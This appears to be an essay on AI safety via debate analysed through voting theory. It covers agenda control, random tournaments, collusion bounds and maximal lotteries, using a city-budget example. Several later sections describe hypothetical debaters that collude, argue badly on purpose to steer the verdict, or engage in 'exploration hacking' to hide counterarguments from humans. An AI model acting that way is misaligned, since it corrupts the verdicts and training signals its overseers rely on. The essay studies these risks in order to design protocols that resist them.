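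Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved a much more general result in 2001, which Berker and colleagues recount. They considered rules that choose one winner from three or more candidates and always elect a candidate whom every voter ranks first. Voters may rank the candidates in any order, and each candidate likes itself best but may rank its rivals in any order. Under these assumptions, every rule except dictatorship, in which one voter decides the result, sometimes gives a candidate a reason to withdraw while all the others stay in.

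A debater deciding whether to propose an answer faces the same choice, because staying out can affect which rival wins. But the theorem matters only if the debater cares which rival wins. It would care if training had given it preferences about the city's budget, or if one model argued for several answers and gained whenever any of them won.

Independence of near-duplicates removes the problem in one special case. Berker and colleagues assume that each candidate wants the winner to be as close to it as possible, counting two candidates as close if they belong to a small group of near-duplicates. Under any single-winner rule that meets Tideman's independence condition, a candidate then never does better by withdrawing. A debater for the smaller housing scheme whose second choice was the full scheme could safely stay in. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. Voters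 may rank two extremists from opposite sides next to each other at the bottom, which makes them near-duplicates despite their opposing views.

### Experiments with language models

Judges can exploit a voting rule too. With all four answers on the list, B beats A by 22 points to 21 under Borda's rule. If one of the five judges who rank the answers A, B, D, C reports A, D, C, B instead, B drops to 20 points and A wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a ranking under any rule that leaves nothing to chance, allows at least three options to win and is not a dictatorship.

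Most experiments with language models have tested how accurate voting rules are, not how easy they are to exploit. The models themselves also voted on the answers, rather than a separate panel. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, reviewed 52 systems in which several models work together and found that most either let one model decide or used plurality. They then compared ten decision methods, including plurality, Borda's rule, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, on multiple-choice tests. Group decisions were generally more accurate than a single model's, often with as few as three voters. The gain depended heavily on the model, and some models hardly improved under any rule.

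Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found no consistent advantage for ranked voting. Groups of three Llama 3 8B models discussed questions from six tests and then voted. Ranked voting scored higher than a simple vote for one answer on two tests and lower on four, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When the models could approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended without a decision, because the models often approved everything.

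Neither study is strong evidence about agenda control. Zhao and colleagues tested how well the rules coped with unreliable models, rather than with models that deliberately misreport their preferences. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, the models were all trying to solve the same task. Both studies also used questions with right answers, so neither shows what happens when models disagree about values.

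Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) have designed a more direct test in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* A model receives its own preferences, everyone else's votes and the voting rule, and must decide how to vote. A program tries every possible vote to check whether the model missed a chance to gain by misreporting its preferences, or misreported them for no benefit. The plan covers 600 elections under plurality, Borda's rule, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and a version of Copeland's rule. They have not yet reported results for any language model.

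The closest evidence comes from simpler neural networks. Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit trained more than 100,000 networks to vote strategically in elections with three to six candidates, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recount. When the networks had limited information about the other votes, Borda's rule was comparatively easy for them to exploit and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard. The networks could change only their own votes. A test of agenda control would also need to let a debater add or withdraw answers and reward it for the panel's final choice.

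## Drawing the order, the bracket or the judge at random

An official who arranges the debates in the order B, A, C, D can get the smaller housing scheme (D) chosen, even though every judge prefers the full one (B). Drawing the order at random takes this power away from the official. Organisers can also draw the pairings of a knockout tournament at random, or pick one judge at random and adopt that judge's first choice.

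| Procedure | What organisers draw | When | Who must not know the result in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | The next answer to enter | After each vote | Debaters, who could lose on purpose to help a later answer, and judges, who could vote with later rounds in mind |
| Random bracket | The pairs for the next round | Just before each round | Debaters, who could fix a debate once they know whom the winner will meet |
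| Random judge | The judge whose first choice wins | After all the judges have chosen | Debaters, who would address that judge alone, and anyone who might put pressure on the judge |

The list must be final before the draw, and nobody should be able to repeat the draw in private. An official who could secretly redraw the order until it produced D would need only twelve attempts on average.

### A random order

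Sincere judges choose A in 10 of the 24 orders counted earlier, B and C in 6 each, and D in 2. The winner depends largely on which answer enters last.

| Last to enter | Winners of the six orders |
|---|---|
| A (fares) | A 6 |
| B (housing) | B 4, A 2 |
| C (debt) | C 6 |
| D (smaller housing scheme) | A 2, B 2, D 2 |

When A enters last, the survivor of the other three is B, and A beats it. When C enters last, the survivor is A, and C beats it. When B or D enters last, the other three answers form a cycle, so the survivor is whichever of them entered third. A random order would therefore still elect D one time in twelve. *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* (Altman and Kleinberg, 2010) gives the same probabilities for this pattern of results.

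Without D, the other three answers would each win a third of the time. Adding D leaves the two housing schemes with a combined chance of a third, but raises the chance of cutting fares to 5/12 and lowers that of repaying debt to 1/4. This happens because D, like B, loses to fares and beats debt. With eight near-duplicate housing schemes of different sizes on the list, the odds would shift further, to 49% for fares, 10% for debt and 41% for some version of housing. Drawing the order at random stops an official from choosing it, but an official who favours fares still gains by adding housing schemes to the list.

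### A random bracket

In a knockout tournament, answers meet in pairs and the winners go on to the next round. Four answers can form three brackets.

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, C against D | A against D | A |
| A against C, B against D | C against B | B |
| A against D, B against C | A against B | A |

Fares therefore win two-thirds of the time and housing one-third. Both procedures take three debates, but the last answer in a random order can win the contest with one victory. An answer needs two victories to win this bracket, so C and D, which each beat only one other answer, cannot win it.

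The bracket is also more likely than a random order to select the Condorcet winner when the panel makes mistakes. Suppose a list of eight includes a Condorcet winner, and each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong. In a bracket, the Condorcet winner needs three correct verdicts and wins 73% of the time. In a random order, it needs between one and seven and wins 65% of the time.

However, the list of answers matters even more here than under a random order. Without D, one of the three remaining answers would skip the first round, and each would win a third of the time. Adding D doubles fares' chance of winning to two thirds and reduces debt's to zero.

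The bracket does not always exclude D either. If someone adds a fifth answer that every judge ranks last, the bracket needs eight places, three of them empty. When organisers fill the places at random, A wins 55% of the time, B 30%, C 11% and D 4%. D wins when A knocks out B, C knocks out A, and D meets no rival except perhaps the fifth answer before facing C in the final. This sequence is possible only because the fifth answer expands the bracket from four places to eight.

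Researchers already use knockouts to choose among answers written by AI models. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), a model judges the answers in pairs drawn afresh each round. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockouts among eight answers. Several AI judges voted on each pair, each judging a different aspect, such as logical soundness. This method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. Guan and Du acknowledge that two strong answers can meet too early, but found that this rarely caused problems.

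Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, did find random pairing a problem when they used tournaments to train models on tasks such as planning a trip. Good answers knocked each other out, which made the rankings less accurate. The findings may differ because Guan and Du wanted one good answer, while Zhang and colleagues wanted to reward every answer according to its rank, so a second-best answer that lost in the first round would get too little reward.

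To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues seed the bracket. They compare every answer with a reference answer, then pair the strongest with the weakest. The resulting rankings were almost as accurate as those from a round robin. But seeding makes the bracket easier to predict, and whoever controls the seeds can influence the verdict. In the city example, housing wins if fares and debt meet in the first round, and fares win under either of the other brackets. *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (2025) lists choosing or altering the seeding among the most widely studied ways to manipulate a knockout. Seeding therefore makes more sense for comparing travel plans of different quality than for a contested choice about a budget.

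### A random judge

If organisers draw one of the eleven judges at random and adopt that judge's first choice, fares win with probability 5/11, and housing and debt with 3/11 each. D never wins and doesn't change the other answers' chances, because no judge ranks it first.

Under this procedure, adding an answer to the list never raises an existing answer's chance of winning. The new answer may become some judges' first choice, but it cannot move support from one existing answer to another. Leaving an answer out can still help another. Without fares on the list, the five judges who rank fares first would choose housing, raising housing's chance to 8/11.

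Judges also have no reason to misreport their first choice, because a judge's choice matters only if the organisers draw that judge, and then the answer they named wins. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes a second procedure with this property, in which organisers collect the rankings, draw two answers at random and let the majority choose between them. A false ranking can then change the result only by electing the answer the judge likes less. Gibbard proved that, when judges submit rankings without ties, every procedure that never rewards misreporting is a random mixture of procedures in which a single judge's ranking decides the result and procedures in which only two fixed answers can win.

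If organisers draw one pair at random, the panel needs to hear only one debate. But D would win one time in six, when the draw paired it with C. A Condorcet winner would win only if it was drawn, which happens half the time with four answers and a fifth of the time with ten. If organisers draw both the pair and the judge at random, each answer's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda total, so B has the best chance, at 22 in 66, and D has 11 in 66. A training run that shows random pairs to single judges works in much the same way.

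Gibbard also showed that, of the procedures his theorem allows, only drawing a judge at random never chooses an answer that every judge ranks below the same alternative. The judges need not have equal chances of being drawn. He considered every procedure the theorem allows "grossly defective" for making community decisions. Brandt (2017) is more favourable in *Rolling the Dice*, arguing that a random dictator is much fairer than a fixed one when every voter has an equal chance of being chosen.

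The main drawback of drawing a judge at random is that, as under plurality, a compromise answer that every judge ranks second cannot win, even if large majorities prefer it to each of the others. The procedure also satisfies fewer judges on average. In a choice between fares and housing, majority voting always satisfies the eight of the eleven judges who prefer fares, or 73% of the panel. A random judge would satisfy an average of 60%, though the three who prefer housing would have a chance of getting it. A single judge with an eccentric view also has a 1-in-11 chance of deciding the outcome.

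On questions with a right answer, drawing one judge also gives up the accuracy that a panel gains when its members make different mistakes.

### What two colluding debaters can gain

Most research on random tournaments concerns sport, where competitors sometimes lose on purpose. At the 2012 London Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose group matches to improve their chances of a medal. The equivalent in AI debate is a debater who deliberately argues badly.

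Altman and Kleinberg distinguish two kinds of collusion. Selfish competitors fix a match only if neither of them becomes less likely to win the tournament. Selfless competitors care only about the chance that either of them wins. Random successive comparisons resist collusion between two selfish competitors, but no procedure that always elects a Condorcet winner can resist collusion by every selfless pair.

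The cycle of fares, housing and debt shows why. The three answers' chances of winning add up to 1, so some pair has a combined chance of at most two-thirds. One answer in that pair beats the other. If the debater for the stronger answer loses that debate on purpose, the other answer beats both its rivals and is certain to win. This raises the pair's combined chance to 1, a gain of at least a third.

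In *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016), Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg proved that a random bracket keeps the gain to this minimum. Two colluders can never raise their combined chance of winning by more than one-third, however many competitors there are. The theorem also covers contests with uncertain results.

The proof rearranges the bracket. Suppose X would beat Y but loses to Y on purpose. This helps the pair only if they meet and X would have lost a later match anyway. Let Z be the last opponent on X's possible path to the title who would beat X.

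1. Swap the part of the bracket that contains Y with the part that contains Z. X now loses to Z before it can meet Y, so the two cannot fix their match.
2. Go back to the original bracket and swap X's part with Z's instead. If X now reaches Y and beats it, X goes on to win the tournament, so losing to Y gains the pair nothing.

So for each bracket in which the fix works, there are two in which it doesn't. The full proof adds smaller swaps to avoid counting the same bracket twice.

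Other procedures allow larger gains. Under a random order, two colluders can raise their combined chance of winning by up to 33 percentage points with four answers and 41 with ten, and the maximum approaches 50 as answers are added. The worst cases resemble the city example, where A beats everything except C, and C beats only A. If C's debater loses to A on purpose, A becomes a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule is more vulnerable. If eleven answers have five wins each, some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/11. One of the two can make the other the outright winner by losing to it, which raises the pair's chance by at least about 82 percentage points.

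Schneider and colleagues recommend publishing a bracket as late as possible, because colluders who know it can tell whether fixing a match will work. Drawing new pairs before each round gives colluders even less to plan with and doesn't change any answer's chance of winning.

*Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) describes another random procedure that organisers could use to exclude answers like D. It has the same one-third limit for two colluders and always chooses from the uncovered set.

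Larger groups can gain more. Schneider and colleagues proved that, under any procedure that always elects a Condorcet winner, three colluders can gain at least two-fifths in some tournament. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) gives such a procedure that limits three colluders' gain to a half. For groups of any size, the best limit in the 2019 paper is two-thirds, and the paper proves that no such procedure can lower it to a half.

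### When one model argues every side

Copies of one model may be much more willing to lose to each other than rival sports teams are. *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) presents a procedure that two competitors cannot exploit if each will lose on purpose only when the pair's total gain is at least eleven times what that competitor gives up. No procedure that always elects a Condorcet winner can prevent such exploitation if competitors will accept a total gain smaller than what the loser gives up, and copies that share an aim might accept any gain at all.

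The one-third limit also assumes that only two competitors collude and that both try to make one of the two win. Suppose one model argues for all four answers and tries to make D, the smaller housing scheme, win. Whenever a copy argues against D, it can argue badly. If this changes enough votes, D beats every other answer and wins in every order and every bracket. Weak arguments could also make D the first choice of most judges, and drawing one judge at random would then not help much.

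The random draw makes the model's task harder. D wins under the order B, A, C, D even if every copy argues as well as it can. To be sure of winning under a random order, D needs a majority against both A and B, and all eleven judges currently prefer B to D. An argument for B bad enough to change six of those votes might arouse suspicion, though a judge who depends on the debaters for information might not notice what it left out.

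Carro and colleagues told their debaters not to concede or abandon their assigned statement, but such instructions offer little protection because a debater can follow them and still leave out its best argument.

The zero-sum reward should discourage losing on purpose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without it, debaters have an incentive to collaborate. A prize for winning the whole tournament could create this problem, so rewarding each debate separately is safer. Even then, training can reinforce a good argument only if the model sometimes makes it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls it "exploration hacking" when a model fails to try strategies that training would reward, for example to keep humans from learning of a counterargument. The proposal depends on evidence that this isn't happening, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence.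 One suggestion is to train one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed. If the opponent's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back.

### Debating before every vote

Debaters who care about the final verdict may also keep quiet. Hafer and Landa (2015) study this in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, using a mathematical model in which two speakers address an audience that then votes on a series of options. An argument may persuade some listeners and put others off, and nobody knows beforehand which effect will be greater.

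In their example, legislators are choosing a tax rate of 18%, 25% or 38%. They vote first between 18% and 38%, and then between the winner and 25%. At first, 25% would beat both other rates, and a majority prefers 38% to 18%. Libby wants a high rate and Rich wants a low one. The only new argument left is about how the tax would affect anti-union private equity firms. It will move the audience towards a higher rate if most listeners turn out to be pro-union, and towards a lower one if not.

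If the rules allow only one debate, before the first vote, both speakers stay silent because each prefers a certain 25% to a gamble between 18% and 38%. If the rules allow another debate before the second vote, Rich can see that 38% will win the first vote and that Libby will then use the argument against 25%. Rich does better to raise the argument at once, while 18% can still win. The legislators therefore hear it before any vote, and the second debate need not take place.

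Hafer and Landa prove that allowing a debate before each vote is necessary and sufficient for there to be an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no one gains by departing alone) in which speakers reveal every argument that could change the result before the first vote. This holds for any list of three or more options and any order of votes. With two options, a single debate is enough. The proof works backwards from the last vote, when only two options remain and one speaker therefore always has a reason to reveal anything that might change the result. Someone then gains by revealing it one vote earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier vote.

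If the rules allow debates before some votes but not others, the order of the votes can change the result even without a cycle, because it determines which options are still available when a speaker decides whether to take a risk.

These results favour a new debate before each vote over a single debate at the start. But the theorem applies to AI debate only if the debaters are rewarded based on the final verdict, since a debater rewarded for winning its current debate gains nothing by saving an argument for later. The model also assumes that the options lie on a line and that each voter prefers options closer to their own position, which rules out cycles like the one in the city example.

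Rich also has to know what the next vote will be. Hiding the order makes it harder to rig a debate, but it could also remove a speaker's reason to reveal an argument early. Hafer and Landa's theorem assumes a known order, so it does not show which effect would be larger.

### Verdicts that change with the draw

If the eleven judges hear the same arguments and keep the same preferences, two draws will produce different verdicts 69% of the time with a random order, 44% with a random bracket and 64% with a random judge. When there is a Condorcet winner and the panel makes no mistakes, a random order and a random bracket both elect it every time. A random judge can give different results whenever the judges disagree about the best answer. If cycles are as rare on panels as in elections, drawing the order or the bracket will seldom affect the verdict, but drawing the judge often will.

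Changing verdicts are a problem for training because the same answer earns a reward one time and not another. Zhang and colleagues found that, as a model's answers became more alike, the noise in an AI judge's scores became about as large as the differences between answers, and training stalled. A random verdict would add more noise. Repeating the draw averages out this noise but does not remove the effect of which answers are on the list. Over many random orders, D would still earn a reward one time in twelve, and its presence would still make fares look better and debt look worse.

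Organisers who have collected full rankings could avoid the draw by rewarding each answer in proportion to its chance of winning. With a random judge, fares would receive 5/11 of the reward, and housing and debt 3/11 each. Brandt points out that a group can also use these probabilities to divide a budget. The city could spend 5/11 of its surplus on fares and split the rest equally between housing and debt, but no judge would have compared that division with the original answers.

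A random verdict is also harder to justify to the people it affects. Residents who wanted the full housing scheme could reasonably ask why the city was building the smaller one, and part of the explanation would be the random order in which the organisers drew the answers. Brandt suggests that people accept lotteries more easily for minor choices, such as where to eat, than for electing a political leader. A lottery is also easier to justify when the decision recurs often. A city that draws lots every year gives each group of residents another chance, but a housing scheme may stand for decades.

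A draw can also conceal tampering. Under a fixed order, residents can see who arranged the debates and ask why they chose that order. If the order is random, D wins one time in twelve without any interference, so a single verdict for D is weak evidence that someone rigged the draw. Organisers would therefore have to make the draw in public or in some other way that outsiders can check.

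## When both debaters name their own answers

Even if the order or bracket is random, someone still has to write the list of candidate answers. The 2018 protocol has no list. Each debater chooses its own answer and the panel compares only those two, so an official can't help an answer by adding others or arranging the comparisons. The result depends instead on which answers the debaters have reason to name.

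### What the holiday example assumes

In the holiday example, the first debater has to name the best destination, because the second can beat any other choice. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person splits a question into sub-questions for an AI to answer. Amplification would take about ten levels of sub-questions to find the best of 1,000 destinations by repeatedly halving the list, while debate needs only an answer and a reply.

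For a panel, the argument assumes a Condorcet winner exists. A cycle among poor destinations does not undermine the argument if some other destination beats all of them.

This assumption is harder to defend when debaters can name any answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a model of random preferences, the probability of a cycle among the answers quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real preferences are more orderly, but some questions still have no Condorcet winner. When three neighbourhoods divide a budget, as in the earlier example, Bob can beat any division Alice names by taking money from one neighbourhood and sharing it between the other two.

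Irving and colleagues allow a debater to answer that a question is too hard to settle, and want judges to reward this answer if the debater can justify it. In the city example, Alice could say that no answer beats all the others and prove it by naming an answer that beats whatever Bob proposes. That would be honest and informative, but the city would still have to decide what to do with its surplus.

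### Naming in turn

Suppose the second debater hears the first debater's answer before choosing its own, and the panel decides by majority.

| First answer | Winning replies |
|---|---|
| A (fares) | C, by 6–5 |
| B (housing) | A, by 8–3 |
| C (debt) | B or D, by 8–3 |
| D (smaller housing scheme) | A, by 8–3, or B, by 11–0 |

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, every answer loses to at least one other, so the second debater can always win. If there is a Condorcet winner, the first debater should name it, and the second can do no better than name it too.

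Having the debaters name their answers in turn does not exclude D. If the first debater names debt, the second can name either housing scheme and win by the same 8–3 vote. A debater that cares only about winning has no reason to choose the full scheme over D, although all eleven judges prefer it.

The first debater loses whatever it says, so its reward doesn't guide its choice either. Yet that choice largely determines the verdict. For example, if the first debater opens with fares, the verdict is debt repayment, and if it opens with housing, the verdict is lower fares.

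If the second debater wins far more than half the time, organisers should suspect a cycle. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* recommends a similar check on speaking order. If reversing the order of the arguments changes the rewards substantially, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Organisers would have to vary the naming order and the speaking order separately to tell whether the second debater's advantage comes from naming an answer second or from having the last word.

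### Three ways to remove the advantage

Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies for any advantage of going first or second. They had the debaters' statements in mind, but all three can also apply to the choice of answers.

One remedy is to borrow *komi* from the board game Go, in which the second player receives extra points to offset the first player's advantage. Here the first debater would need the bonus. If it opened with fares, one extra vote would let it tie 6–6 against debt, and two would let it win 7–6. But organisers cannot know the right bonus until they know how the answers compare. If there were a Condorcet winner, a two-vote bonus could also let the first debater win with an answer that the panel rejects 6–5.

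Another remedy is to hold two debates, with each debater going first in one, and judge who did better overall. If organisers count wins, the city example always ends in a draw. If they add up votes, each debater should open with fares, which lose by the narrowest margin, and reply with debt. The debaters then have equal totals, but debt wins both debates.

The third remedy is for both debaters to act at the same time. Irving and colleagues warn that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn. Elsewhere they propose letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier steps, which would make lies easier to spot. With this remedy, organisers would have to withhold that access until both debaters had named their answers. Otherwise, one could again see the other's answer and choose a reply to beat it.

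### Naming at once

When both debaters name their answers at the same time, a predictable debater loses. If Alice always says fares, Bob can beat her by saying debt, and if she always says debt, he can beat her by saying housing. As in rock, paper, scissors, each debater has to vary its answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models the choice of answers as a zero-sum game of this kind, in which both sides have the same options.

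The table shows how many of the eleven votes each answer gets against each possible opponent. If both debaters name the same answer, we assume each has an even chance of winning.

| Answer named | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 3 | – | 8 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 3 | – | 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 8 | – |

If the majority decides, each debater in equilibrium names A, B and C with probability 1/3 and never names D. Against an opponent playing this way, each of A, B and C beats one of the three answers, loses to another and draws with itself, for an even chance overall. D beats only C, so it wins a third of the time.

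If organisers instead draw one judge at random to decide the debate, a debater's chance of winning is its share of the votes. The equilibrium probabilities change to 5/11 for A, 1/11 for B and 5/11 for C. Against this mixture, A, B and C each receive 5.5 votes on average, while D receives 5. For A, the calculation is (5 × 5.5 + 1 × 8 + 5 × 5)/11 = 5.5.

The probabilities differ because a majority verdict treats 6–5 and 8–3 as equal wins, while under a random judge the larger margin counts for more. Fares beat housing by five votes but lose to debt by only one, so if debaters named housing as often as debt, fares would be the better choice. For the gains and losses to balance, debaters have to name housing only a fifth as often as debt.

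In both cases the verdicts follow the same probabilities as the debaters' choices, because every answer they name wins half its debates. This holds only if organisers use the same rule for the reward and the verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest scoring debates on a scale rather than as a win or a loss, since a debater that is behind might otherwise gamble on a misleading argument. A panel could do this by rewarding debaters according to their share of the votes. If the city still adopted the majority's choice, it would repay debt 62% of the time, nearly twice as often as under win-or-loss scoring. It would cut fares 29% of the time and build housing 9%.

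### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists knew about both equilibria long before AI debate. Laslier, Laffond and Le Breton (1993), in *The bipartisan set of a tournament game*, studied the game in which two players each name an outcome and the player whose outcome beats the other's wins. They proved that this game has a unique equilibrium, and called the outcomes that players name in equilibrium the *bipartisan set*. In the city example, the bipartisan set is A, B and C.

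The version that counts votes produces a *maximal lottery*, a random choice among answers with the probabilities set so that no other answer beats it on average, weighing each comparison by its majority margin. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it further in 1984. A maximal lottery always exists, and it is unique if the number of judges is odd. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, so chance matters much less often than when organisers draw a judge. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports that, in simulations with up to 30 options, a maximal lottery gave fewer than four of them on average any chance of winning.

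The same paper, by Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig, proves a theorem directly relevant to agenda control. The theorem combines composition-consistency, the stricter condition on near-duplicates described earlier, with *population-consistency*, which requires that if two separate panels choose the same lottery, the combined panel chooses it too.

These conditions are meant to protect against a planner who divides up the voters or introduces variants of an option to change the result. The paper proves that no rule without a lottery can meet both conditions, given some basic requirements such as decisiveness, and that maximal lotteries are the only rule with a lottery that meets both. The version with equal probabilities of 1/3 must therefore fail at least one of the theorem's conditions.

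The original proof described voters only as fractions of a population. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to groups with a fixed number of voters, such as a panel of eleven. Both versions assume an unlimited supply of possible answers, which suits debaters that can always write another one. With a finite supply, other rules can also meet the conditions.

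### Why near-duplicates do not help, and what still does

The smaller housing scheme does no better than the full one against fares or debt, and loses to the full one 11–0. A debater that wants to win will not name the smaller scheme, so the other debater need not prepare for it, and the probabilities of the other answers stay the same. Adding more housing schemes that everyone ranks just below the full one would not change these probabilities either. By contrast, adding D made housing the winner under Borda's rule and raised fares' chance of winning in a random order.

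If judges disagree about which near-duplicate is best, debaters may name several. These all receive the same votes against any answer outside the group, so the group's total probability stays the same and only the split within it changes.

This protection requires every judge to rank the near-duplicates next to each other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that exact copies cannot affect a maximal lottery, but almost identical answers can, however small the difference. Suppose debaters may name only fares or debt. Debt wins 6–5, so both name it. If a slightly different debt plan is then allowed, and one judge who prefers the old plan to fares prefers fares to the new plan, fares can beat the new plan 6–5. If the new plan also beats the old one 6–5, the three answers form a cycle and each wins a third of the time, so one judge's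 view of a small change has raised fares' chance of winning from zero to one in three.

Answers that are not near-duplicates can have a similar effect. If organisers allow only fares, debt and the smaller housing scheme, those three also form a cycle. Debt's chance falls from 1 to 5/11, with fares at 5/11 and the smaller scheme at 1/11. Whoever decides which answers are allowed therefore keeps some control over the agenda, even if nobody writes a list.

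Judges, too, can exploit a maximal lottery by misreporting their preferences, except when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose one of the five judges who rank the answers A, B, D, C votes for housing over fares. Fares now beats housing by only 7–4. This makes housing a safer choice against debt, so debaters name debt less often. The probabilities become 5/9 for fares, 1/9 for housing and 3/9 for debt, so the judge's vote against fares has raised the chance that fares wins from 45% to 56%.

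### Training models towards the equilibrium

Developers already train models with a game much like this one, but without debates. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, a model plays against copies of itself and earns more reward when people prefer its response to the copy's. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the equilibrium of this game is a maximal lottery.

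They also tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by training it on 2,048 simulated choices between pairs of colours and then asking for its favourite. When the simulated people's preferences formed a cycle, the model trained by self-play named each colour about a third of the time. A model trained in the standard way, with a reward model, always named the same colour.

Another of their tests came closer to agenda control. Three of five simulated people preferred blue to red, and the standard method chose blue. Adding green, which nobody ranked first, made the standard method switch to red. The self-play method chose blue both times. This is good evidence that the theory can work in practice, but the question had only three one-word answers.

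There is also a case for maximal lotteries when people's preferences differ in strength. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem for the setting where each person contributes only one comparison, so developers cannot tell how strongly anyone feels. Under a standard model of how people choose, no method can guarantee losing a smaller share of people's total satisfaction in the worst case than maximal lotteries do.

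In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) find the equilibrium without retraining the model. They sample several answers to a question, use a preference model to compare every pair, calculate the equilibrium and draw an answer from it. On a summarisation dataset, this method matched the win rate of a model fine-tuned on preferences.

Their error bound is 3*εC*, where *ε* measures the preference model's error and *C* measures how poorly the sampling covers the possible answers. *C* is at least 1 divided by the probability of the rarest answer. If that answer appears once in 100 samples and *ε* is 0.001, the bound is 0.3, so no answer beats the result more than 65% of the time. This guarantee would need about 3,000 samples. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

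The bound shows how sampling can let the agenda affect the outcome again. If the model that generates the answers never proposes cutting fares, housing beats every remaining answer and wins with certainty. The calculation is correct for the answers it covers, but the model has in effect determined which answers were included.

Larger experiments provide less evidence about cycles. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the Direct Nash Optimization method. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o supplied model answers, rated the training answers and judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

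More importantly for agenda control, the practical method cannot represent a cycle in judges' preferences, because it scores each answer separately and trains on pairs with clearly different scores. The gains show that training improves answers by GPT-4o's standards, but not that it would produce a maximal lottery when judges' preferences contain a cycle.

### Stopping before equilibrium

Even with accurate comparisons, training may never settle on one answer. If a model names fares, training against it rewards naming debt. Housing is then the best reply to debt, and fares the best reply to housing, so the model could cycle through the three answers indefinitely. The finished model recommends whichever answer it was naming when training stopped. Someone who chose when to stop could therefore choose the answer without changing the judges or the debates.

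Irving and colleagues worried about a different cycle, in which debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again. They knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play would settle at an equilibrium. They suggested training debaters against a pool of their earlier versions, which sometimes helps.

Later theory gives a partial answer. The guarantee in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies to the average of all the versions produced during training, with an error proportional to 1/√*T* after *T* rounds. Developers could use that average by keeping every version and picking one at random for each question. The theory behind Direct Nash Optimization also requires this, but Tsai and colleagues note that the practical method keeps a single version and loses the guarantee.

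Other methods can make the latest version converge by penalising it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one developers started with. But the penalty changes the equilibrium, so the choice of reference model affects the verdict. For example, if the reference model rarely mentions debt repayment, the trained model will tend to mention it less often than the maximal lottery prescribes.

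### Unequal debaters and debaters with a stake

The equilibrium also assumes that debaters are equally persuasive. Suppose Alice argues slightly better than Bob and can win one extra vote in any debate. When she defends lower fares, they now beat debt 6–5 and also beat every other answer. She can name fares every time, and Bob cannot get another answer adopted. This one-vote advantage raises the chance that lower fares are adopted from a third to certainty. Using two copies of the same model should prevent this.

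But copies of one model may also prefer the same result. Suppose first that only Bob wants the smaller housing scheme and always names it, while Alice keeps playing her equilibrium strategy.

| How the panel decides | Bob's chance of winning, normally | Bob's chance of winning with D | How often the city builds D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| One random judge | 50% | 45% | 45% |

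With a random judge, Bob gives up less than five percentage points of its chance of winning and gets its preferred answer nearly half the time. This works only until Alice notices, because Alice can then name the full scheme and win every vote.

If both debaters want D, they can both name it, because the protocol allows identical answers. Each debater still wins half the time, so neither loses reward on average. Training should break this arrangement as soon as one copy tries the full scheme and wins 11–0. A model that avoided trying it would keep the arrangement going, which is the exploration hacking problem from the previous section.

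Naming answers in turn makes the job even easier. The first debater expects to lose anyway, so it gives up nothing by opening with debt, and the second can then win by answering D. Even a slight preference for D could decide the verdict, because the reward gives neither debater an incentive to choose anything else.

### More than two debaters

Irving and colleagues also consider a version with more agents, in which a new pair of debaters takes over at each step and the judge decides which member of each pair made the better statement. A later debater then has no reason to defend an earlier debater's lie. But judging a single statement in the middle of a debate may be much harder than judging the whole debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. This design would not remove the cycle from the city example, because the opening pair would still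 face the same choice of answers.

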